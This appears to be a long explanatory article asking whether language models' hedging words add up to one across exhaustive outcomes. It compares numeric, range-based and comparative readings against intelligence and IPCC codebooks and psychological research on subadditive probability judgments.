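# Whether language models' hedging words add up across exhaustive outcomes

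## What it means for words about likelihood to add up

Hedging words, such as "likely", "could", "possible" and "unlikely", indicate how likely a statement is to be true. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them where people do, such as in lists of diagnoses, forecasts and explanations of why code fails. Sometimes the hedged outcomes in an answer cover every possibility, so their probabilities have to sum to one.

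Suppose a driver tells an assistant that a car won't start, and that a mechanic has narrowed the cause to three parts, exactly one of which has failed. The assistant answers that the battery is a likely cause, the starter motor a possible one and the ignition switch an unlikely one. What total probability do those three words imply?

That depends on which numbers are assigned to the words, and no official list exists. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models one word at a time, with no event attached, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. Converted to probabilities, "likely" and "unlikely" together came to about 0.96 and "possible" to about 0.51, so the answer about the car totals 1.47. The older surveys of people that Petridis and colleagues use as a benchmark give 0.85 and 0.37, for a total of 1.22. Another table of human readings, in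 *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), has 0.46 for "possible" and 0.20 for "unlikely". With the 0.72 for "likely" that it takes from a 1967 study, the total is 1.38. All three totals are well above one, though they only add averages for single words, and nobody in these studies judged the three causes together. With the models' averages, the battery and the ignition switch together get 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for the starter motor that the assistant called possible.

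### Exclusive and exhaustive outcomes

Outcomes are exclusive when no two of them can both be true, and exhaustive when at least one of them must be. A set with both properties is a partition: exactly one member happens. (From here on, "exhaustive set" means a set of this kind.)

The rule about the total is easiest to see with many cars. If a mechanic sorts a hundred cars with the same symptoms into three bays according to which part failed, each car goes into exactly one bay, so the three shares sum to one. A single car has no shares to count, so the rule needs a different argument. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) treats uncertainty as weight spread over the ways the world might be. Exactly one answer is correct in each possible world, so each world's weight counts toward exactly one answer, and the answers' weights must sum to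 the total weight.

Probabilities that fit together in this way are coherent, which means that at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Kato (2026) makes this definition concrete in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the three possible worlds for the car are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these triples. Every such average sums to one, so 0.72, 0.46 and 0.20 are not coherent.

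The outcomes in everyday answers often don't form a partition. Two parts can fail at once, so the outcomes overlap and a total above one may be correct. Or the list may omit the true cause, in which case a total below one is right because the remainder belongs to "something else". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) deals with this by stating in every question that exactly one of three labels applies. Without such a statement, a total of 1.4 may only show that the reader's list of outcomes differs from the model's.

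When the set really is exhaustive, a total of 1.4 leads to wrong estimates and losing bets. If every repair costs 300 euros, a driver who weights each repair by its probability will expect a bill of 420 euros for a job that can only cost 300. Dividing everything by 1.4 brings the total back to one, but it also lowers "likely" from 0.72 to about 0.51, even though nothing in the answer shows that "likely" was too high. The excess may all have come from "possible". Someone who accepts the three numbers as fair prices for bets will pay more for a full set than the one winning bet can return, so they will lose money whichever repair the car needs.

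Software that acts on probabilities has the same problem. Li and colleagues give the example of a fact-checking system that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and, when asked the opposite question, puts the chance that it is unsupported at 0.6. A rule that acts on any probability above one half will accept either the claim or its denial, depending on which question the programmer wrote.

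### Coherence and calibration

Most research on how models express uncertainty measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent of them happen. Checking calibration requires many cases with known outcomes. A reader can check coherence on a single case by adding up the numbers for one car, without knowing which part failed.

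Coherent probabilities can still be useless. Li and colleagues point out that a system could give 1/3 to each of three labels, and 2/3 to each statement that a label does not apply, for every item. It would pass all their checks without providing any information about any item. Such a system might even be calibrated, if each label turns out to be correct a third of the time. A system can also be coherent without being calibrated. For example, an assistant might give every car 0.8 for the battery, 0.15 for the starter motor and 0.05 for the ignition switch, in a garage where the starter motor is usually to blame. These probabilities are wrong even though they add up to 1, and Kato notes that a check on coherence alone can never expose this kind of error.

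The reverse case is less intuitive. Kato gives an example, adapted here to the garage. Half the cars have a dead battery. A forecaster asked "Is it the battery?" answers 1 when it is and 0 when it is not. When asked "Is it something other than the battery?", the same forecaster always answers 0.5, and for half the cars it is something else. The answers to each question are calibrated on their own, but the two answers for each car total 1.5 if the battery is dead and 0.5 if it is not, when they should total 1.

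Those totals average one because, as Kato proves, answers that are calibrated on every question must be coherent on average. So if the separate probabilities for the three parts sum to 1.4 on average over a long run of cars, at least one of the three questions is getting miscalibrated answers. We can conclude this without knowing what caused any of the breakdowns. A total of 1.4 for one car is not enough to show miscalibration.

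A model can also be well calibrated and still be confident in rival answers. Matta and colleagues consider a model that attaches its overall accuracy, say 0.7, to every answer it gives. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone tell which answers to trust. The scores are also incoherent whenever the model gives different answers to the same question on different tries, since three incompatible answers at 0.7 each total 2.1.

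### Words, stated numbers and token probabilities

The "likely" in the answer about the car is a hedging word. If the assistant had written "70 percent", that would be a verbalized probability. A token probability is a number the model computes while writing, and it doesn't appear in the answer. Models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. A researcher with access to these numbers can ask "Is it the battery?" and read the probability the model assigns to "yes".

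Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that the chance of an answer can differ from the chance of an event, so token probabilities should not be treated as what the model really believes, with its stated numbers and words as reports of that belief. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a model that aims to predict correctly should answer "heads" every time, since no other policy is right more often. The token probability of "heads" is then close to 1, while the chance of heads is still 0.6. Text written without that aim distorts probabilities in other ways. For example, writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so models that learn from their text lean towards green bananas. Wagner and Abend prefer that the model report its probabilities openly, in numbers or in words such as "likely a but possibly b". They add that someone outside the model must check that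 the reported numbers follow the rules of probability. Checking words in the same way also requires a codebook, a table that assigns each hedging word a number or a range.

A model's token probabilities and verbalized probabilities can differ widely. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the token probabilities summed to about 0.74 on average and the verbalized probabilities to about 1.05. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token probability on the same items.

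The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers' mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

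Whether hedging words are better calibrated than token probabilities depends on the task. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared token probabilities, verbalized numbers and hedging words in 23 versions of fairly small models, using human readings to turn the words into probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and verbalized numbers the worst, with words in between. When the models had to answer freely, words did better than token probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.490 against 0.537, though both gaps are very large. The multiple-choice token probabilities can't show whether a model's probabilities add up, because Terranova and colleagues divide the probabilities of the four option letters by their sum, as is usual, which makes them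 total one whatever the model computes.

Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch between words and internal signals is a defect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures how well a model's hedging tracks its tendency to give the same answer on repeated tries, and reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the leading models, where 1 is a perfect match. Wagner and Abend object to an earlier study that made the same comparison. They argue that to be as accurate as possible, a model should repeat its best guess even when it is unsure, so we should expect steady answers with hesitant wording. They seem right about what repetition measures, but their objection leaves open whether the wording matches the chance of being correct. On either view, testing whether the token probabilities are coherent would not show whether the words are.

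### "Likely" and "possible" make different claims

In all the totals so far, "possible" counts as a lower degree of likelihood than "likely". Sherman Kent argued against this view of "possible" in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for American intelligence analysts. In one example, a briefing officer has found a new airfield and wonders whether its owners will lengthen the runway. Calling this "possible" means only that it is neither certain nor out of the question, while "probably" also gives a degree of likelihood. Kent illustrates the point with a race in which any of ten horses can possibly win, including one with three legs. All ten wins can be called "possible" without contradiction, but counting each as 0.46 would give a total of 4.6.

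Kent lists "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms of "possible", so the point covers a large share of the hedges in ordinary prose. He concedes that people also use "possible" for low odds, "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which the word stands for anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. Since readers don't agree on one sense, that average may not match what any of them means by the word.

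Some linguists, as Ulmer and colleagues summarize, treat all such words as thresholds. A word is true of an event when the event's probability exceeds a certain level. If the level is one half for "likely" and zero for "possible", then probabilities of 0.6 for the battery and 0.3 for the starter motor satisfy both words and leave 0.1 for the unlikely ignition switch, so the answer that totalled 1.4 is coherent under this reading.

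Kent's own chart of odds also lets the three words add up to 1, though with less room. It puts "probable", and its synonym "likely", at 0.75, give or take about 0.12, and "probably not", and its synonym "unlikely", at 0.30, give or take about 0.10. Although the midpoints total 1.05, the ranges also include 0.65 and 0.20, which leave 0.15 for a cause that is merely possible. But if the assistant had called both the battery and the starter motor "likely", even the lowest values on the chart would sum to 1.26, and no reading of the third word could bring the total down to 1.

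### From single words to whole answers

No published study appears to have collected a model's hedging words for every outcome in an exhaustive set and scored the total. Petridis and colleagues come close, but they test words singly and in pairs of opposites, which leaves out "possible". Li and colleagues cover whole partitions, but with probabilities instead of words. Answering the question therefore requires combining several pieces of evidence.

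The first link is a rule for deciding when a set of words is coherent, given that each word covers a range and "possible" may exclude only zero. Any such rule depends on how people use the words, and people's own judgments of exhaustive outcomes do not always sum to one. The second link is the numbers that models attach to the words. The third is a model's probability estimates, which can be incoherent even when it attaches sensible numbers to words. This link covers whether the probabilities for separate outcomes sum to one, how much the total changes with the way of asking, and whether training can correct it. The fourth is the choice of words, because a model may describe coherent estimates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as "likely", "likely" and "possible". Few studies measure more than one or two of these links on the same model, so combining their findings assumes that what holds for one model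 roughly holds for another.

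## How to test whether a set of words is coherent

Probabilities for an exhaustive set of outcomes are coherent when they sum to one. To test words, someone first has to decide what each word means about the probability of its outcome. "Likely" could mean a single number, a range of numbers, the different numbers that readers have in mind, or a comparison with the other outcomes. Each interpretation leads to its own test, and the tests disagree about ordinary answers like the one about the car, in which the battery was a likely cause, the starter motor a possible one and the ignition switch an unlikely one.

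### One number for each word

The simplest test replaces each word with the average number people assign to it and adds up the results. The earlier totals for the car were calculated this way. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski) presents an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people rated each of 19 phrases from 0 to 100. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) uses these answers to calculate averages of 72.6 for "likely", 39.7 for "could happen" and 19 for "unlikely". The quiz didn't include "possible", but with "could happen" in its place, the answer about the car totals 131 percent.

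This test also rejects answers that nobody would object to. A forecaster who calls rain quite likely and a dry day quite unlikely has expressed one opinion in two ways. *Variability in Interpretation of Dutch Probability Phrases* (2019) cites a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman in which people gave "quite likely" an average of 79 and "quite unlikely" an average of 11, so the forecast totals only 90. A tester could tolerate an error of ten points, but would have no basis in the averages for choosing ten instead of five or twenty.

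### A range for each word

If each word covers a range of probabilities, the test no longer needs an arbitrary tolerance. The words are coherent if you can pick one probability from each outcome's range so that they sum to 1. This is possible exactly when the bottoms of the ranges sum to at most 1 and the tops sum to at least 1. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki state this condition in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) and credit it to de Campos and colleagues, who studied probability intervals in detail.

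Suppose suitable probabilities exist. Each is at least its *l* and at most its *u*, so adding them up gives *L* ≤ 1 ≤ *U*, as noted in the appendix to *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022).

Now suppose instead that *L* ≤ 1 ≤ *U*. Start every outcome at the bottom of its range, and move each one the same fraction *a* of the way to the top:

*p* = *l* + *a*(*u* − *l*)

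The total is then *L* + *a*(*U* − *L*), which equals 1 when *a* = (1 − *L*)/(*U* − *L*). Since 1 lies between *L* and *U*, *a* lies between 0 and 1, and every probability stays within its range. (If *L* and *U* are equal, both must be 1, so the bottoms of the ranges already add up to 1.) The formula comes from *The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022), which recommends it for choosing a single set of probabilities to bet with. Here it only serves to show that at least one set of probabilities within the ranges adds up to 1.

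The size of a violation is *L* − 1 when the bottoms total too much, 1 − *U* when the tops total too little, and zero otherwise. This is the smallest total amount by which probabilities must fall outside their ranges to sum to 1. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, interprets the bottom of a range as the limit of what someone will pay for a bet that returns 1 if the outcome happens. Someone whose bottoms total 1.10 will therefore lose about 0.10 on a full set of bets whatever happens. Someone whose tops total 0.90 will sell the full set for slightly more than 0.90 and then have to pay out 1.

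### Three official codebooks

Several organisations publish probability ranges for the terms their writers use. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires American intelligence analysts to choose from a fixed list of terms in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. British analysts use the probability yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). According to Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), the panel had not updated this framework by 2020, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

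| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| very unlikely: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25–35% | unlikely: 0–33% |
| roughly even chance: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
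| likely: 55–80% | likely or probable: about 55–75% | likely: 66–100% |
| very likely: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80–90% | very likely: 90–100% |
| almost certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | virtually certain: 99–100% |

Under the ICD 203 ranges, two mutually exclusive outcomes can't both be "likely", because their probabilities would total at least 110 percent. If they are the only possible outcomes, they can't both be "unlikely" either, because the total would be at most 90 percent. One "likely" and two "unlikely" outcomes are coherent, because their minimum probabilities total 95 percent and their maximums total 170. Adding a third "unlikely" outcome makes the set incoherent, because it raises the minimum total to 115 percent.

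The next table compares these results with the other two codebooks. Each cell has the lowest and highest total that the ranges allow, and a set passes if 100 lies between them.

| Words for the whole set | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely, likely | 110–160: fails | 110–150: fails | 132–200: fails |
| unlikely, unlikely | 40–90: fails | 50–70: fails | 0–66: fails |
| likely, unlikely, unlikely | 95–170: passes | 105–145: fails | 66–166: passes |
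| likely, and three times unlikely | 115–215: fails | 130–180: fails | 66–199: passes |

Two "likely" outcomes are incoherent under all three codebooks, and so are two "unlikely" outcomes with no third option. Results for the longer sets differ. The set in the third row fails on the British yardstick by only five points, which may not matter because the yardstick's bounds are approximate. Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy", so three "unlikely" outcomes, which can total up to 99 percent on that scale, shouldn't count as a contradiction.

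Ranges work much better than single numbers for testing sets of three terms. If we replace each ICD 203 range with its midpoint, no choice of three terms adds up to exactly 100%, so every answer about three causes would count as incoherent.

Words that pass together also narrow each other's ranges. When the battery is "likely" and the other two parts are "unlikely", the other two have at least 40 percent between them. The battery can therefore have at most 60 percent, although the range for "likely" extends to 80. Similarly, neither of the other parts can have more than 25. Within these narrower ranges, Cuzzolin's formula gives 56.7, 21.7 and 21.7. Destercke and colleagues call a set of ranges "reachable" when both ends of every range are still possible. The narrowing matters if a user then asks the assistant for a number, because 70 percent for the battery would fit the range for "likely"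 but contradict calling the other two parts "unlikely".

A codebook can also have gaps. The British yardstick's terms can't coherently describe a fair coin, because none of them covers a probability of exactly 50 percent, and calling both sides a "realistic possibility" gives a total just under 100 percent. ICD 203 covers this case with "roughly even chance."

Another difference is whether a strong claim includes the weaker ones. On the IPCC's scale, an outcome with a 99 percent chance is both "virtually certain" and "likely", since the range for "likely" runs to 100 percent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that readers may instead assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. This matters if one outcome is called "likely" and its only rival "exceptionally unlikely". Under the official ranges, the two can add up to 100 percent, at 99 and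 1. If "likely" stopped at 90, they could reach only 91, so the pair would be incoherent. Calling a 99 percent chance "likely" is true but weaker than the evidence allows, which seems more like poor word choice than incoherence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues draw one conclusion about whole sets of outcomes, which is that if an outcome is "likely", all its alternatives are "unlikely". This is a simple case of the range test, because a "likely" outcome has a probability of at least 66 percent, which leaves at most about a third for everything else.

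### Many unlikely outcomes

ICD 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent, so the term can describe every outcome in an exhaustive set only if the set has at least 5 outcomes and at most 20. A set of 21 would fail because its probabilities would total at least 105 percent. In general, a term with a range from *l* to *u* can describe every one of *n* outcomes only if *n* is at least 1/*u* and at most 1/*l*.

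A lottery shows that the upper limit isn't part of the words' ordinary meaning. If 1,000 people each hold one ticket in a lottery with one winner, each ticket is very unlikely to win. Nobody hears a contradiction in this, although under ICD 203 the bottoms of the ranges total 5,000 percent. Even the lowest term, "almost no chance", gives a total of 1,000 percent, because its range starts at 1 percent, while each ticket's chance is 0.1 percent.

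The problem comes from the range's lower limit. An analyst who has to use the list must describe a 2 percent chance as "almost no chance", so "very unlikely" excludes it. Someone who isn't using the list may well call a 2 percent chance very unlikely. The IPCC's low terms all start at zero, so they pass the lottery example with any number of tickets. The British "remote chance" passes too, but "highly unlikely" starts at about 10 percent and fails with as few as 11 outcomes.

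This matters for testing language models, because lists of diagnoses or causes can be long. A model might call one disease "likely" and ten others "very unlikely", using "likely" for 70 percent and "very unlikely" for 3 percent. Those probabilities total 100 percent, but the ICD 203 ranges for the same words start at 55 and 5 percent, so they total at least 105. If a model had never been shown the codebook, scoring it with these ranges would make it seem more incoherent as its lists grew longer, even if it used its words sensibly.

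### A spread of readers

An official range shows what a writer should mean by a word, but readers may understand it differently. In an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. Their best estimates fell within the ICD 203 ranges 59 percent of the time without a guide to the terms, and 82 percent of the time when the range followed the word in brackets. Assistants usually write "likely" without giving a range, so an official codebook is only a rough guide to what their users understand.

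The difference can be large, as with the British term "realistic possibility". The UK government assigns it about 40 to just under 50 percent, and says that its ranges match an average reader's understanding, in context, as closely as possible. In Kucharski's quiz, which supplied no context, the median answer was 60 percent. A tenth of people said 25 or less, and another tenth said 80 or more.

A tester can treat each reader as having a personal codebook, instead of using one for everyone, and count how many readers would find a set of words coherent. The tester should sample whole readers, not a separate number for each word, because combining numbers from different people can produce a total that none of them has in mind. If two causes are both "likely", a reader who takes the word as 75 percent will normally apply that number to both and get 150 percent. The two causes fit only if the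 reader puts "likely" at 50 percent or lower. Only about a tenth of the people in the quiz gave 60 percent or less, so fewer than one in ten readers could accept the pair.

For the car, the averages total 131, but readers' answers vary widely. Thimons reports standard deviations of 10.3 for "likely", 18.2 for "could happen" and 11.3 for "unlikely". If a reader's three answers are unrelated and the totals follow a bell curve, the totals have a standard deviation of about 24, and roughly one reader in seven would get a total between 90 and 110. For example, a reader could give the unexceptional answers of 60 for "likely", 15 for "could happen" and 25 for "unlikely", which total exactly 100.

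Testers don't have to assume that the answers are unrelated. The data file in TidyTuesday's *How likely is ‘likely’?* (2026) has an identifier for each person, so they can add up each person's own numbers. A person who misreads a phrase will look incoherent, so the data need some cleaning. Kucharski drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, which removes mistakes such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Thimons notes that the people in the quiz were mostly educated native speakers of English, so the results may not hold for other users.

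A test based on single numbers is too strict even when each reader supplies their own. By the same rough calculation, only about four readers in ten would get a total between 90% and 110% for two outcomes called "likely" and "unlikely", even though that pair is about as unproblematic as a set of words can be. Asking each reader for a range would fix this. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest probability they would assign to each of the seven ICD 203 terms. A tester could apply the range test to each person's answers and report the share of people for whom a set passes.

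Keeping readers separate is especially useful for "possible". According to *Variability in Interpretation of Dutch Probability Phrases*, Mosteller and Youtz found in 1990 that people agreed "impossible" meant around 3 percent, but different groups gave "possible" distinct meanings. An average across these groups may not describe anyone's interpretation. Counting readers would show that an answer is coherent for one group and incoherent for another.

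### Comparisons instead of numbers

A hedging word may not carry a number at all. A mechanic who says "it's likely the battery" may mean only that the battery is a better bet than any other part. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows how to test judgments of this sort. In his example, a football match can end in a win, a draw or a loss for the home team, and someone makes three judgments:

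- The team is at least as likely not to win as to win.
- A win is at least as probable as a draw.
- A draw is at least as probable as a loss.

The judgments are consistent if some set of probabilities satisfies all three and sums to 1. Many sets do, and together they fill a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw are equally probable and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has a probability of one half, and a draw and a loss have a quarter each. At the third, all three results are equally probable. The judgments therefore limit the probability of a win to between 1/3 and 1/2, even though the person never mentioned a number.

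Replacing the comparisons with the ranges they imply loses information. The ranges are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. They also allow probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which make a draw more probable than a win and so contradict the second judgment. Walley shows that losing this information affects decisions. A bet that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw can't have a negative expected value under the original judgments, but with the ranges alone its expected value could be as low as −1/6.

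For the car, we can take "likely" to mean "more probable than any rival", "possible" to mean "above zero" and "unlikely" to mean "less probable than not". The assistant's answer passes because its words fit, for example, probabilities of 0.5 for the battery, 0.3 for the starter motor and 0.2 for the ignition switch. An answer that called two causes "likely" would fail, since each would have to be more probable than the other. Calling every lottery ticket "unlikely" passes, because each ticket is less likely to win than to lose.

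The weakness of this reading is that "likely" can then describe a very low probability. In a set of 21 outcomes, one outcome could have 6 percent and the others 4.7 percent each. The 6 percent outcome would count as "likely", though most readers would feel misled if they learned the number. ICD 203 would require at least 55 percent.

Comparisons with single rivals also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose the battery has a 0.4 probability of being at fault and the other two parts have 0.3 each. The battery is more probable than either rival, so "it's likely the battery" is true. But if the other two parts are grouped together as "somewhere else", they have a probability of 0.6, so "it's likely not the battery" is also true. The two sentences sound contradictory, but on this reading both describe the same coherent probabilities.

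The threshold view of hedging words, which Ulmer and colleagues summarize, avoids this problem if the threshold for "likely" is one half. The battery must then be more probable than all its rivals combined, so at 0.4 it isn't likely. If there are only two outcomes, the more probable one is always above one half, but with three or more, the most probable one can be below it. Experiments would have to show whether people use "likely" to mean the most probable outcome or one with a probability above one half.

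### Matching the reading to the word

One way to choose between these readings is to test them on descriptions that are clearly coherent. In Kent's race, any of ten horses can possibly win. In a second example, a breakdown has three equally probable causes, and a mechanic calls each one possible. If "possible" stands for an average number, the probabilities of the three causes add up to 1.38 with the human figure of 0.46, and to 1.19 with the figure for "could happen" from Kucharski's quiz. Three uses of the British term "realistic possibility" add up to at least 1.2, so it can't replace the ordinary word either. Of these readings, only "above zero" makes both descriptions coherent.

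That reading still catches contradictions. If the battery is certainly to blame, no other part can possibly be, so a set with one "certain" and one "possible" cause fails. But an answer made up entirely of "could", "may" and "possible" will always pass, so a model that hedged everything with "could" would get a perfect coherence score without telling users anything about which outcome to expect. A fair test should report how many of the model's answers were worded in a way that could have failed.

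A cautious tester could treat "likely" as any probability above one half and "unlikely" as any probability below it. A set of these two words then fails only when more than one outcome is "likely", or when there are only two outcomes and both are "unlikely". This test will miss many doubtful answers, but all three official codebooks reject the same two patterns, so it's hard to attribute a failure to the choice of codebook. Narrower ranges catch more doubtful answers but also raise false alarms like the one in the lottery.

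A tester can read some words as numbers, others as ranges and others as comparisons, because all three restrict the same unknown probabilities. In his 1996 paper, Walley writes that an expert system (a program that reasons from specialists' knowledge) should ideally accept whatever judgments its users can make, including "A is very likely" and "A is more probable than B", and check that they are consistent. The judgments are consistent when at least one set of probabilities satisfies every restriction.

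For the car, we can take "likely" and "unlikely" from ICD 203 and let "possible" mean only "above zero". The battery then needs at least 55 percent and the ignition switch at least 20, which leaves at most 25 for the starter motor. The answer is therefore coherent, even though it totalled 131 percent with averages. These restrictions allow the "unlikely" ignition switch to be more probable than the "possible" starter motor, which most listeners would not expect. If we also require the starter motor to be at least as probable as the switch, the answer is still coherent, but only within narrow ranges. The battery must have between 55 and 60 percent, the starter motor between 20 and 25, and the ignition switch between 20 and 22.5.

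## How people judge and describe exhaustive outcomes

An answer can pass the range test even if the speaker has no coherent set of probabilities in mind. To test whether people's probabilities are coherent, psychologists have asked them to judge every outcome in an exhaustive set, in percentages or in words. The percentages usually add up to 100% when there are two outcomes, but often don't when there are more. People use the words by different rules and may never have meant them to add up.

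### Numbers for two outcomes and for more

In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Windschitl (2000) gave 440 psychology students short stories that each ended with a fixed set of possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. Among the students who answered in percentages, the average totals were 99 to 105 for two outcomes, 115 to 126 for a Senate race with three, and 132 for a case with four suspects. For two outcomes, 79 percent of these students gave answers that totaled exactly 100.

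People give probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent even when they can see the correct ones. In *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed 369 people a bar chart of forecasts for sea level or for infections with a new COVID-19 variant. They divided the chart into low, middle and high parts and asked what probability experts would give each one. Only 26 percent of people gave three numbers that added up to 100. In one version about sea level, the correct probabilities for the three parts were 42, 15 and 43 percent, but the average answers were 48.5, 49.7 and 45.5, for a total of 144.

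Psychologists call such judgments subadditive, because the whole is less than the sum of its parts. Tversky and Koehler explain them in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people judge how strongly the evidence supports each possibility and then turn this support into a probability. If *s*(A) is the support for an outcome A, and *s*(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

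*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The judged probability of B is *s*(B) divided by the same denominator, so with two outcomes the judged probabilities add up to 1 whatever the support for each.

With three outcomes, someone judging the battery has to compare it with "one of the other parts". The theory's main assumption is that a vague alternative like this often gets less support than the total its members would get separately. Suppose each of the three parts has a support of 1. "One of the other parts" should then get 2. If it gets only 1.5, the battery's judged probability is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The other two parts also get 0.4 when judged this way, so the total is 1.2.

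The theory also predicts that spelling out the ways a battery can fail raises the judged probability of battery failure, and that spelling out what else could be wrong lowers it. *Support Theory* reports experiments that confirm both predictions, and finds that the excess is larger when people judge probabilities than frequencies.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derive the same pattern from random error. They assume that people estimate an event's probability by counting how often it occurs among the episodes they remember, and that they misread each episode with a small probability *d*. They then count a share *d* of the episodes without the event by mistake, and miss a share *d* of the episodes with it. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is

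*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = *p* + *d* − 2*dp*

These mistakes raise the average estimate for a rare event, because there are more episodes without the event to misread than episodes with it. The estimates for *n* exhaustive outcomes add up to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d* on average, where *d* is the error rate. Two outcomes therefore total 1 at any error rate. With an error rate of 0.1, three outcomes total 1.1 and ten total 1.8.

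A single error rate comes close to matching Windschitl's percentages. The total of 1.32 for four suspects implies that *d* is 0.16, which predicts a total of 1.16 for three outcomes. The observed averages for the Senate race were 1.15 in one version of the story and 1.26 in another. But as long as people read most episodes correctly, noise can pull an average estimate towards one half but not past it, and in another version of the sea-level question, the average estimate was 64 percent for a middle part of the chart that held 42 percent. Support theory allows this result if people give the two ends of the chart, taken together, much too little weight.

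### When two outcomes don't total one

People's totals for two outcomes sometimes change with the strength of the evidence, which neither account allows. In the noise formula, the errors for the two outcomes cancel. In support theory, doubling the support for both outcomes leaves the fractions unchanged.

Windschitl describes a 1998 experiment in which McKenzie taught people the symptoms of two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. One group learned which symptoms distinguish the diseases from each other, while the other learned about each disease separately. Both groups then estimated the probability of each disease for patients who had exactly one of the two. The first group's probabilities largely added up to one. The second group's totals tended to exceed one when a patient's symptoms fitted both diseases, and to fall below one when they fitted neither.

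Macchi, Osherson and Krantz documented totals below one, called superadditive, for pairs of outcomes in 1999. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below one in their experiments and extended support theory to cover them. Brenner and Rottenstreich, whose work Windschitl also summarizes, trace some low totals to how people interpret categories. When people judge whether a random graduate is a salesperson or a social worker, they may interpret the job they are judging more narrowly than the alternative, so less evidence seems to apply to each job when they judge it.

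Weak evidence had a similar effect in Windschitl's second experiment, in which 372 students read descriptions of two people. Pat, a 23-year-old rock climber who plays bass in a band, came from a set containing only elementary school teachers and librarians. Sally, who has a degree in communication studies, public relations experience and leadership qualities, came from a set of politicians and journalists. Students who placed a bet before giving any numbers then put Pat's chances of being a teacher at 49 percent and a librarian at 36 percent on average, a total of only 85 percent even though he had to be one or the other. Sally's two chances totaled just under 100 percent.

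In these cases, people seem to judge each outcome mainly by the evidence that bears directly on it. Pat doesn't sound like a librarian, so people give "librarian" a low probability. He doesn't sound like a teacher either, which should raise that probability, but people give this too little weight.

### Words depend on the strongest rival

If you hold 3 of the 10 tickets in a raffle, your chance of winning is 30 percent whether seven other people hold one ticket each or one person holds the other seven. The first raffle may feel more promising because nobody has more tickets than you. Windschitl and Wells (1998) open *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* with this example and then test similar cases.

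In Windschitl and Wells's first experiment, 192 people imagined holding 21 of 88 tickets, a 24 percent chance. For half of them, no rival had more than 15 tickets. For the other half, one rival had 52. People who answered in percentages gave average estimates of about 33 percent in the first group and 31 percent in the second, which was not a reliable difference. Others chose one of eleven phrases, scored from 0 for "impossible" to 10 for "certain", with "as likely as unlikely" at 5 and "slightly likely" at 6. Their answers averaged 6.1 in the first group and 5.3 in the second, so both groups rated a 24 percent chance as more likely than unlikely on average.

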